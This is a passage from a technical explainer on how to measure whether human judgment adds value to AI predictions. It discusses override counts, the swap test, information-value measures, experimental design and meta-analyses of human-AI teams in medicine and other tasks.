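Both members are calibrated. For instance, the AI assigns a 90% probability of yes to 30 cases, and the answer is yes in 27 of them. Each member alone gets five cases wrong. But a team that averages the two probabilities gets six wrong, because it answers yes whenever one member assigns 90% and the other 40%. Following the more confident member produces the same six errors. The AI's 90% is accurate across those 30 cases as a whole, but not across the subset where the human assigns 40%.

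A team with records of past cases could see that the answer has always been no when one member said 90% and the other said 40%, and it would get all 64 right. The theorem shows only that no rule for combining calibrated probabilities is safe in every situation, unless it amounts to following one member. It doesn't show that teams can't beat their members, or even that averaging usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around this limit on combining rules: independent errors, which a team can't usually guarantee, and data on which outcomes follow each combination of the members' predictions.

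The exception for certainty suggests a third, more modest role for the human, which is to override the AI only when certain. If the human is never wrong when certain, this can't lower accuracy. Being 95% sure isn't enough for that guarantee. The theorem also depends on scoring answers as right or wrong. The ambiguity decomposition implies that, under squared error, averaging the probabilities is never worse than using the least accurate source alone.

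Other impossibility results use a stricter standard for success. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares a team with an imaginary chooser who takes the better of the members' answers in every case. A rule that picks one of those answers can match this chooser but never beat it. In version A of the ten diagnoses, a team that scored nine would achieve synergy in the usual sense but fail Ferrario's test.

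### Counting helpful and harmful overrides

Researchers who record the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can see where a team gains and loses. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, sort cases into the eight possible patterns of right and wrong. These are their counts for radiologists who read knee MRI scans, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision:

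| Human's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |

Campagner and colleagues prove that if the AI is the more accurate member and the team never changes an answer they agree on, the team achieves synergy exactly when helpful overrides outnumber harmful ones. In the MRI data, the radiologists made 202 overrides that corrected the AI and 238 that introduced an error. They also changed 12 shared answers, 11 of them for the worse. The team therefore got 46 fewer readings right than the AI alone. The AI scored 80%, the radiologists alone 76% and the team 77%, which is augmentation without synergy.

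The result could have been much better. The AI made 306 errors, and the radiologists' first answers were right in 223 of those cases, or 73%. They were right in 77% of the cases the AI got right, so the two sets of errors were nearly independent. Someone who always picked the right answer when the two disagreed would have scored about 95%.

But the radiologists were poor at telling which disagreements they were right about. They kept their own answer 91% of the time when they were right and 84% of the time when the AI was right. The AI was right in 284 disagreements and the radiologists in 223, so to do better than the AI alone, they needed to be more than 1.27 times as likely to keep their answer when right as when wrong. They were only 1.08 times as likely. For the 90% AI and the 75% human, the ratio would have to be above 3.

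These figures need caution. The AI was simulated, so its mistakes depended on how the researchers set up the study, and the near-independence may not carry over to a real system. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), the original report, also gives better results for the teams. Radiologists who answered first and then saw the AI's answer without an explanation scored 84–85%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 81–86%. Only those who answered first and then saw the AI's answer with an explanation did no better than the AI, at 73–80%. These results are hard to reconcile with a team score of 77%, so the counts illustrate the method better than they measure what radiologists add.

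Campagner and colleagues apply the same analysis to seven clinical datasets, in all of which the doctors first answered without the AI's advice.

| Dataset | AI used | AI alone | Human alone | Team | Helpful overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 80% | 76% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 70% | 59% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | Simulated | 83% | 73% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
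| Endoscopy, inflammation | Simulated | 81% | 78% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | Simulated | 80% | 83% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 78% | 79% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | Real | 73% | 77% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The team beat the human alone in all seven datasets. It also beat the AI in the three where the human was stronger, but did worse than the AI in the four where the AI was stronger. The counts reported by Campagner and colleagues suggest that doctors in those four datasets were not selective enough about overriding the AI. A stronger AI is right in more of the disagreements, so doctors need to override it more selectively, yet they kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements in all four datasets. This explanation is simpler than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues describe. They suggest that a strong AI discourages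 people from correcting it, but these doctors were hardly reluctant to do so.

The colorectal data come from Reverberi and colleagues' study. The errors overlapped heavily. The endoscopists were right on 86% of the readings the AI got right, but on only 52% of those it got wrong. Yet the endoscopists working with the AI did better than either alone, because they were much better at choosing between the two answers. They kept their own answer 64% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but only 23% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. The confidence signals they picked up from the AI probably helped.

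However, the 73% for the AI counts an output as an error if the endoscopist found it uncertain or didn't notice it, and these make up about half of the AI's errors. Excluding these outputs, the AI's accuracy is 85%. An endoscopist who keeps a correct diagnosis when the AI offers none hasn't corrected the AI, so 954 overstates the number of helpful overrides. The endoscopists also gave their two answers at least two weeks apart, and some of the changes may come from a doctor judging the same clip differently the second time. That would help explain why the final answer changed in 418 cases where the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's were both right or both wrong, compared with only 12 in the MRI data.

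## Tests and experiments that detect human added value

Counting overrides shows how a team used the human's judgment, but not whether that judgment contained useful information that the team ignored. To find out, researchers need three records for each past case: the information available to the AI, what the human concluded without seeing the AI's answer, and what turned out to be true. Many organisations already have such records because people made these decisions before any AI did.

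### An expert who predicts badly but knows something

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, start from an invented forecasting problem. The outcome is

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise.

The algorithm sees only *X*, and its best possible forecast is simply *X*. The expert sees both *X* and *U*, so *U* is private information. But the expert uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is positive or negative, and is erratic as well:

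expert's estimate = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + noise,

where sign(*X*) is 1 if *X* is positive and −1 if it is negative.

In the simulated version, *X* ranges from −2 to 2, *U* ranges from −1 to 1, and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1. The algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. The best possible rescaling reduces the expert's error only to 1.92.

Suppose a second expert ignores *U* and answers sign(*X*) + noise. This expert's average squared error is also 2.67, so the two experts score the same in a head-to-head comparison. But combining the first expert's answers with the algorithm's, at weights of 0.21 and 0.79, gives a squared error 8% lower than the algorithm's alone, whereas the best weight for the second expert is zero.

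### The swap test

Alur and colleagues' test can distinguish these two experts without any model of how they think. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that the data may lead researchers to reject, is that the expert's judgment carries no information about the outcome beyond what is already in *X*. In symbols,

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*,

where *Ŷ* is the expert's judgment, ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

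Suppose two patients look identical in every respect that the algorithm can see, and a doctor admits one and sends the other home. If the doctor has no private information, the choice between them was arbitrary, and swapping the two decisions would do no harm on average. If the doctor tends to admit the right one, swapping adds errors. The test applies this idea to many pairs:

1. Pair cases that are identical, or as close as possible, on everything the algorithm sees.
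2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two judgments. Leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Measure the error of the shuffled judgments.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Count how often the shuffled judgments have a smaller error than the real ones, settling ties by a coin toss.

The p-value is the share from step 5, plus a small correction for the limited number of shuffles. It is the probability that experts without private information would have done at least this well by luck.

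With 1,000 simulated cases and 100 pairs, the test detected the first expert's use of *U* in 94% of runs. When the researchers also matched the pairs on *U*, so that no private information remained to detect, the test gave a false alarm in 3% of runs.

The cases in each pair have to be similar, though. If one patient is visibly sicker, a doctor can pick the right one using information that the algorithm also has. In another simulation, Alur and colleagues gave the experts no private information and forced all 500 cases into 250 pairs. Many of the pairs were poor matches, and the test wrongly detected private information every time.

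The test can also miss real expertise when there are few cases. In a simulation where the algorithm's information was worthless, 1,200 cases gave the test an 80% chance of detecting experts who were right in about 60% of pairs. With 200 cases, the experts had to be right in about 75% of pairs for the same chance of detection. A high p-value from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that people add nothing.

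When an AI reads scans or free text, no two cases are identical, so researchers can instead pair cases that received the same score from the AI. This supports a narrower conclusion than pairing cases with identical inputs, because a better algorithm might extract the expert's information from the same scans. If the test finds that experts add information even when the inputs are identical, no algorithm limited to those inputs could replace their contribution.

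### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician decided whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which converts nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

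The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, which they defined as an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had such an outcome.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
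| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score was up to 24 points more accurate than the physicians. But following the most accurate rule would mean sending home 27% of the patients who go on to have an adverse outcome, which no emergency department would accept. The physicians were evidently trying to miss as few of these patients as possible, and they did slightly better than the score when its threshold was set to miss as few as they did.

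The swap test avoids this problem. When decisions and outcomes are both yes or no, a swap matters only if exactly one patient in the pair had an adverse outcome and the physicians admitted exactly one of them. Such a swap either adds one missed patient and one needless admission or removes one of each, so the result doesn't depend on how much worse a miss is than a needless admission.

| Pairs | Physicians admitted the right patient | Physicians admitted the wrong patient | p-value |
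|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In the first four rows, both patients in every pair were identical on all nine inputs. In the fourth row, physicians without private information should have been right in about 22 of the 44 pairs that mattered, but they were right in 42. Pairing patients by their score instead of the nine inputs gave a similar result, with 36 right and 3 wrong. The physicians may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine inputs.

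This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something extra, but it doesn't mean they knew a lot. Shuffling the 1,000 pairs would add 40 errors on average among 2,000 patients, so the physicians' private information improved their accuracy by about two percentage points. They admitted so many people that most pairs were uninformative.

Admission may also have affected the recorded outcome. An urgent procedure could count only if it took place in hospital, so a bleed that would have stopped on its own might count as an adverse outcome in an admitted patient but not in one sent home. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decided on the procedure and that they tracked patients who returned. That reduces the problem, but they would still have missed patients who went to a hospital outside the system.

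### Checking whether the human improves predictions

A simpler check doesn't require pairs. Researchers fit one model that predicts the outcome from the AI's score and another that also uses the human's judgment, then compare their predictions on cases not used to fit either model. If the second model predicts better, the human adds information, and the drop in error is an estimate of how much.

For the check to work, the human must have judged each case before seeing the AI's answer, or the AI's influence will show up as agreement. The first model should also be able to correct the AI's score for systematic error, or the human will get credit for a correction that could be made without one. The second model should be able to give the human's judgment more weight in some cases, such as when the AI's confidence is low.

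Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, ran a version of this check on the same bleeding patients. They used 2,893 patients to build seven groups by predicted risk, chosen so that no simple decision tree could find much further difference within a group. They then used the physicians' decisions to adjust the prediction within each group. On the remaining 724 patients, squared error fell 5.5%, from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which the researchers did not consider significant.

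This is compatible with the very low p-values from the swap test. The physicians' contribution seems to be real but small, and 724 patients are too few to estimate it precisely. The confidence intervals of the two errors overlap heavily, but a patient-by-patient comparison would be more sensitive because both predictions cover the same patients. The physicians' recorded decisions were also a coarse measure of what they knew. A physician who admits two patients may think one is far sicker than the other, and a record of estimated risks would have captured that difference.

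The seven groups also suggest where to use physicians. One policy followed physicians' decisions in a single group and applied a rule to everyone else, which automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who had no adverse outcome, while physicians admitted 77.0%. But it caught only 97.4% of adverse outcomes, and guidelines call for at least 99%. The researchers also selected the most promising policies using results from the 724 test patients, so these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

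*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists and the algorithms were about equally good overall at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But on 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, all eight algorithms predicted a collapse, and the radiologists correctly rejected some of the false alarms. All three radiologists scored higher than every algorithm on these cases by a measure of correlation with the right answer.

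Anyone who gives the same answer every time has a correlation of zero, so that gain is smaller than it sounds. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so always saying yes would be right 106 times. Two of the radiologists were right 107 times and the third 97 times. Replacing the algorithms' answer with a radiologist's would have added at most one correct diagnosis.

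The radiologists did have useful information, however. When the first radiologist agreed with the algorithms, the patient had a collapsed lung 79% of the time, compared with 49% when the radiologist disagreed. That is a big difference, but 49% is almost exactly the point where the best yes-or-no answer would change. If a false alarm were somewhat worse than a miss, the radiologist's "no" would be worth following, and it could also be a good reason to order another scan.

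### Putting a value on the information

Whether information is worth anything depends on whether it would change a decision, and by how much that decision would improve. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, build a measure on this. They imagine an ideal decision maker who knows from past cases how every possible combination of judgments relates to the outcome, and who always makes the best choice. If *R* is this decision maker's average payoff, then

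value of the human's judgment = *R*(AI's and human's judgments) − *R*(AI's judgment alone).

This is the human's potential added value, expressed in whatever units the payoff uses.

In Guo and colleagues' umbrella decision, getting wet is a loss of 100 and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50, so the umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain is above one in three. On days when the AI forecasts a 30% chance of rain, the best choice using the AI alone is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30. Suppose a person who looks at the sky can sort these days into two equal groups, with rain on 50% of days in one and 10% in the other. Taking the umbrella only in the first group reduces the average loss to 17.5, so the person's judgment is worth 12.5 a day. If the groups instead had rain on 32% and 28% of days, the umbrella would stay at home either way, and what the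 person knows beyond the AI's forecast would be worth nothing for this decision.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure and applies it to real data. One application uses chest X-rays to predict heart problems, with blood tests as the right answer. The researchers compared five AI models with radiologists' written reports. Every model contained information that the reports lacked, worth at least 20% of the total available information value, and the reports also added information to every model. The study may underestimate how much the reports add, because the researchers used software to reduce each one to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain".

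In another application, 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and the unaided human judgments about 15%. The judgments people made after seeing the AI's prediction contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves, so people failed to use much of the information they had.

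Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicts how well real teams do. They built two AIs that estimated house prices almost equally well, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The first AI used two features of each house that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them. By one measure, it offered more than twice as much information beyond human guesses as the second. The 421 participants then revised their guesses after seeing one AI's estimate. Average error fell by 6.2 percentage points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.555). The first AI reduced error clearly more than the second, by 6.9 points compared with 5.3, only when the screen also highlighted the features behind the information that people lacked. Without any explanation, it did slightly worse than the second, so the extra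 information alone did not make it more helpful.

The measure has two practical weaknesses. First, nobody has an ideal decision maker, so researchers must approximate one with a predictive model, and the result depends on which model they choose. In the heart data, three reasonable choices put the total value of the available information at 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108. Second, the value depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted, which people may disagree about. To address this, Guo and colleagues repeat the calculation for every threshold at which someone might act. One of their five models contained the most information at every threshold, so it was the best choice however the errors were weighted.

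### Why "either was right" is the wrong count

The share of cases in which either the AI or the human was right can't replace these tests, because it can be high even when the human adds nothing. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, and a person answers the same cases by tossing a coin. The coin is right on half of the AI's misses, so at least one of them is right on 90% of cases. With three coins, the figure is 97.5%. But the coins can't help anyone improve on the AI's answers. When a coin disagrees with the AI, the AI is still right 80% of the time, and nothing about the coin shows in which disagreements the AI is wrong.

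As with the ten diagnoses, the count relies on correct answers that a team doesn't have when it decides. Guo and colleagues make a related criticism of judging decisions in hindsight rather than against the best result possible with the information available at the time. In the knee MRI data, at least one of the AI and the radiologist was right on about 95% of readings, 15 percentage points above the AI alone. Replacing the radiologists with coin flips would have produced 10 of those 15 points.

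Lucky guesses are less of a problem when there are many possible answers. A random guess at a rare disease is almost never right, so if doctors name the correct disease in many of the cases that an AI misses, luck doesn't explain it. Even then, the number of such cases is only an upper limit on how many of the AI's misses the doctors would correct in practice.

All of the earlier checks correctly show that the coin adds no value. Swapping its answers between similar cases makes no difference on average, adding them to a prediction doesn't improve it on new cases, and their information value is zero.

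Poor accuracy doesn't prove that a judgment is worthless. In an extreme example from Guo and colleagues, two signals are each a random 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the AI sees one signal and a human sees the other. Each is right half the time alone, but together they are always right. A coin flip would also be right half the time, but it would add nothing to the AI's prediction.

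### What different experiments estimate

Tests on past records show whether people know something useful, but only an experiment can show what they will do once they see an AI's answer. Different experimental designs suit different questions.

| Design | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head comparison | Which of the two is more accurate alone | Any effect of combining them |
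| Human with and without AI | Augmentation | Whether the team beats the AI alone |
| Three arms: human alone, AI alone, team | Synergy and realised added value for one arrangement | What another arrangement would achieve |
| Independent judgments, recorded before any advice and combined afterwards | Potential added value, as far as the combination rules tried can capture it | How people react to advice |
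| Random removal of human review in live use | Realised added value of the review under real conditions | Why the review helps or harms |
| Planted errors mixed with correct answers | Shares of errors caught and of correct answers wrongly overridden | How often real errors occur, and whether they resemble the planted ones |

The second design is popular with people deciding whether to buy an AI, and it works well for that. It is of little use for deciding whether to keep the human, because people with AI can outperform people alone without outperforming the AI alone. Adding the third arm, the AI alone, usually takes little extra work, because researchers already have the AI's answers and only need to score them.

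Recording independent judgments first lets researchers try many combination rules on the same data. They can test an average, a rule that consults the human when the AI is unsure, and a rule that follows the human only when the human is certain, without recruiting anyone again. They have to confirm the winning rule on new cases, since the best of 20 rules will look good partly by luck.

The closest thing to a direct test of whether a better AI makes the human unnecessary is to remove the human from randomly chosen cases. An insurer whose staff review every claim an AI has assessed could skip the review for a random 5% and compare the results with those of the reviewed claims. Unlike a laboratory study, this captures the effects of everything the reviewers know, their fatigue and their workload. Skipping the review is acceptable only if a missed error does limited damage or a later check would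 catch it. The insurer must also measure outcomes independently of the review, because if it counted only errors that reviewers reported, the unreviewed claims would appear to have none.

Planted errors are useful when real ones are too rare to study. Let *e* be the AI's real error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then

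realised added value = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of planted errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct answers. The reviewer raises accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI errs 10% of the time, but lowers it by 0.4 points when the AI errs 1% of the time. A test that reports only the catch rate would make this reviewer look equally valuable in both cases.

The false override rate is also harder to measure than it seems. Even if a reviewer handles 1,000 correct answers without a false override, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. Tests with many planted errors can exaggerate the share of errors that reviewers catch in normal work, because reviewers may be more alert when one case in ten contains an error than when one in a thousand does.

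### How many cases an experiment needs

Suppose an AI makes errors in 1% of cases and human review would lower this to 0.7%. Review would then remove nearly a third of all errors, which in medicine could easily justify its cost. To detect the difference by comparing a group of cases with review and a group without, the number needed in each group is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

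where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 1% and 0.7%, the answer is about 14,700, so the experiment needs roughly 15,000 cases per arm. At that size, researchers would expect about 150 errors without review and 105 with it.

| Error rate without review | Error rate with review | Cases needed per arm |
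|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 610 |
| 10% | 7% | 1,350 |
| 1% | 0.7% | 14,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.07% | 148,000 |

Review removes 30% of errors in every row, but each tenfold fall in the error rate means it takes about ten times as many cases to detect that benefit. A small study of a very accurate AI will therefore usually find "no significant benefit" from human review, even if there is one. Even Microsoft's 304 complex cases would be too few, because if physicians had cut MAI-DxO's error rate from 17% to 12%, showing it would have taken about 775 cases per arm.

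The numbers also hold only if errors are independent. An experiment that assigns each reviewer to one arm, instead of assigning cases at random, may need several times as many cases because differences between reviewers add noise.

Comparing the AI's answer with the team's answer on the same cases is much more efficient, because only cases where the human overrode the AI can affect the result. Suppose helpful overrides occur in 0.5% of cases and harmful ones in 0.2%, which again lowers errors from 1% to 0.7%. Detecting this takes about 6,100 cases in total, compared with 29,400 for two separate arms. Only about 43 of the 6,100 would contain an override, and researchers would need to establish the right answer only for those. A hospital can make this comparison during ordinary work if it logs the AI's original answer alongside the final one.

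This shortcut fails when the decision changes what researchers can observe. If a doctor overrides an AI and admits a patient who then recovers, nobody knows what would have happened had the patient stayed home. Randomly removing human review from some cases is then the better design, even though it requires a larger sample.

### Which human, what information and which outcome

The results of these experiments also depend on who takes part. The three radiologists in the X-ray study correctly rejected 43%, 48% and 19% of the algorithms' shared false alarms, so a study with only one of them could have led to different conclusions about radiologists. The participants in the deepfake and house price experiments were members of the public recruited online, so their results are a poor guide to what a forensic analyst or an estate agent would add.

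Researchers also decide what information the human gets. The physicians in the bleeding study had examined and spoken to their patients, while the radiologists in the X-ray study saw only the image. Alur and colleagues therefore treat the X-ray result as a lower bound on what radiologists can contribute. A study of added value should give people the same information and time they would have on the job. Giving reviewers 20 minutes per case when they will have two in practice overstates their contribution, and giving them too little time understates it.

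The definition of the right answer can also favour one side. For the X-rays, the right answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists tend to misread a certain shadow, their shared mistake will count as correct and the algorithm's better answer as an error. The blood tests that Guo and colleagues used don't have this bias, although they measure something slightly different from what a radiologist looks for.

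### Should evaluations score teams?

Most AI benchmarks still compare AI with people head to head or don't include people at all. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should routinely score human-AI teams, largely because developers improve what benchmarks measure. Benchmarks that reward beating people therefore steer developers toward AI that replaces people and away from skills such as asking good questions and admitting uncertainty. The paper also cites earlier work in which making an AI more accurate on its own made the team worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would fail.

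The incentive argument may be right, but it is about what developers should build and gives no reason to expect that people add value to existing systems. Measuring teams directly could show whether they do, depending on what the teams are compared with. Kulveit and colleagues mainly ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI, which on its own measures only augmentation. They also ask whether teams achieve what neither member could alone, and answering that requires scoring the AI alone on the same tasks.

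Testing an AI on a fixed set of questions takes hours, while recruiting people and observing them can take months. So Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers: standalone benchmarks for basic screening, faster substitutes for team tests during development, and tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. The substitutes would include AI models that imitate human users. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that current imitations underrepresent human biases, fatigue and the variety of real users, and would use them only for early screening.

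That weakness is especially serious for measuring added value, because a simulated human built from a similar language model may well share the AI's errors. Such a test could find that people add nothing only because it used simulated people instead of real ones.

Ferrario and colleagues argue that synergy in a team test is best seen as defeasible evidence, which later findings can overturn, that the team's way of working is reliable. They have in mind a patient or regulator who must decide whether to accept a team's answer and can't check it directly. A record of synergy on similar cases gives that person a reason to trust the process.

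Synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI never makes a mistake, no team can beat it, but a team that always follows it is perfectly reliable. An untrained user might improve a good AI's results on one set of cases and worsen them on the next. Whether evidence of synergy carries over to new cases depends on the AI, the task and the working arrangement staying the same. A software update or a change in the mix of patients can invalidate the evidence.

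Ferrario and colleagues point out that to measure synergy, researchers need the right answers, the human's and the AI's separate judgments (including any revisions), the rules under which the two worked together, and the team's final answer. Many organisations save only the final answer, so nobody can work out afterwards whether the human improved on the AI.

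## What happens when people decide with AI advice

The best evidence for removing people comes from experiments that test the human alone, the AI alone, and the two as a team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than the humans alone but worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

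### The average team

The experiments scored tasks in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted 370 comparisons to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation: team against human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
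| Synergy: team against the better of human and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy where the human was better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Synergy in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in tasks with an open-ended product | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, an augmentation of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it, which is a good reason to give people AI. But the fourth row is the relevant one for the inference, because it covers experiments in which the AI outperformed people head to head. In those experiments, giving a person the AI's output and the final say produced worse results, on average, than using the AI alone.

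The results varied widely across experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98% of the variation in synergy reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so −0.54 is a poor forecast for any particular team.

### Fake reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a study that used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and classifying bird images. They compare the scores for the reviews and the birds.

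| Task | AI alone | Human alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are better than the AI overall are also better at judging when to trust it. The scores fit this hypothesis. On the reviews, the AI led by 18 points, so if people had kept their own answer in a random 22% of disagreements, they would have lowered the AI's score by 0.22 × 18 = 4 points. The score did fall by 4 points, so the result can be explained without any ability to tell good overrides from bad ones. These people may have had little to contribute anyway, since their own 55% is close to what guessing would score if half the reviews were fake. On the birds, choosing at random between the two answers would have given a score between 73% and 81%. People scored 90% with the AI's advice, so they must have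 been good at telling which answer to use.

Synergy also depends on who is better alone for a simpler reason. A person with the final say starts from their own level of skill. If that person is already better than the AI, any improvement from the advice counts as synergy, but if the AI is better, the person has to improve by more than the AI's lead. The advice raised scores by 14 points on the reviews and by only 9 on the birds, yet only the bird team achieved synergy, because the people on it were already better than the AI.

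### One arrangement, tested many times

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, the AI gave its output and a person then made the final decision. The averages therefore measure how well people use AI output when they make the final decision, not how much useful information they had.

Few of the experiments tested alternatives to having a person decide with AI advice. Only three divided the task in advance, giving some parts to the person and others to the AI. Their average synergy was positive, at 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. Only about 10% of the comparisons involved open-ended tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that teams do better at these because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. That sounds plausible, and the average synergy for open-ended tasks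 is significantly higher than for tasks with fixed options, but it isn't significantly different from zero.

Two popular remedies made no significant difference across the experiments: showing how confident the AI was, and explaining its answer.

Results in medicine are similar. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 clinical studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that teams rarely achieve full complementarity. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Clinicians who looked at the case and the AI's output together benefited more than those who judged the case before seeing the output.

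Neither finding shows who adds the most to an AI. If a junior and a senior doctor both copy a strong AI, the junior improves more because they started lower, but neither contributes anything. Seeing the AI's output from the start might likewise help because it encourages copying. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 clinical studies by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently, which also makes the results hard to pool.

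### Most participants never learned whether they were right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' averages and found that most participants had no chance to learn when to trust the AI. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

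| Conditions | Comparisons | Synergy (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The findings in the last two rows may be why explanations made no difference on average. An explanation can sound convincing whether or not the AI is right, and people who never see the right answer can't learn which explanations tend to come with mistakes.

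This evidence is suggestive at best. Both estimates with feedback have intervals that include zero, and the more encouraging one is based on only 24 comparisons. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for each of the factors Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, one at a time, and the direction of the effect never changed. But ten papers are too few to separate the effects of several factors at once.

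In the three studies with case-by-case data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had informative signals. Following the AI more closely raises a team's score toward the AI's. To exceed the AI's score, people also have to learn when *not* to follow it, which is harder when the AI is rarely wrong. Feedback is also scarce in many jobs. A radiologist may learn what happened to a patient only months later, or never.

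### How 227 radiologists used an AI's predictions

Most of these experiments show only that a team lost accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, designed theirs to find out how the loss happens. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of each of several conditions. For each reading, they varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether he or she saw the patient's clinical history. The AI had only the X-ray, so the history gave radiologists information the AI lacked. The researchers used the average opinion of five chest specialists as the right answer.

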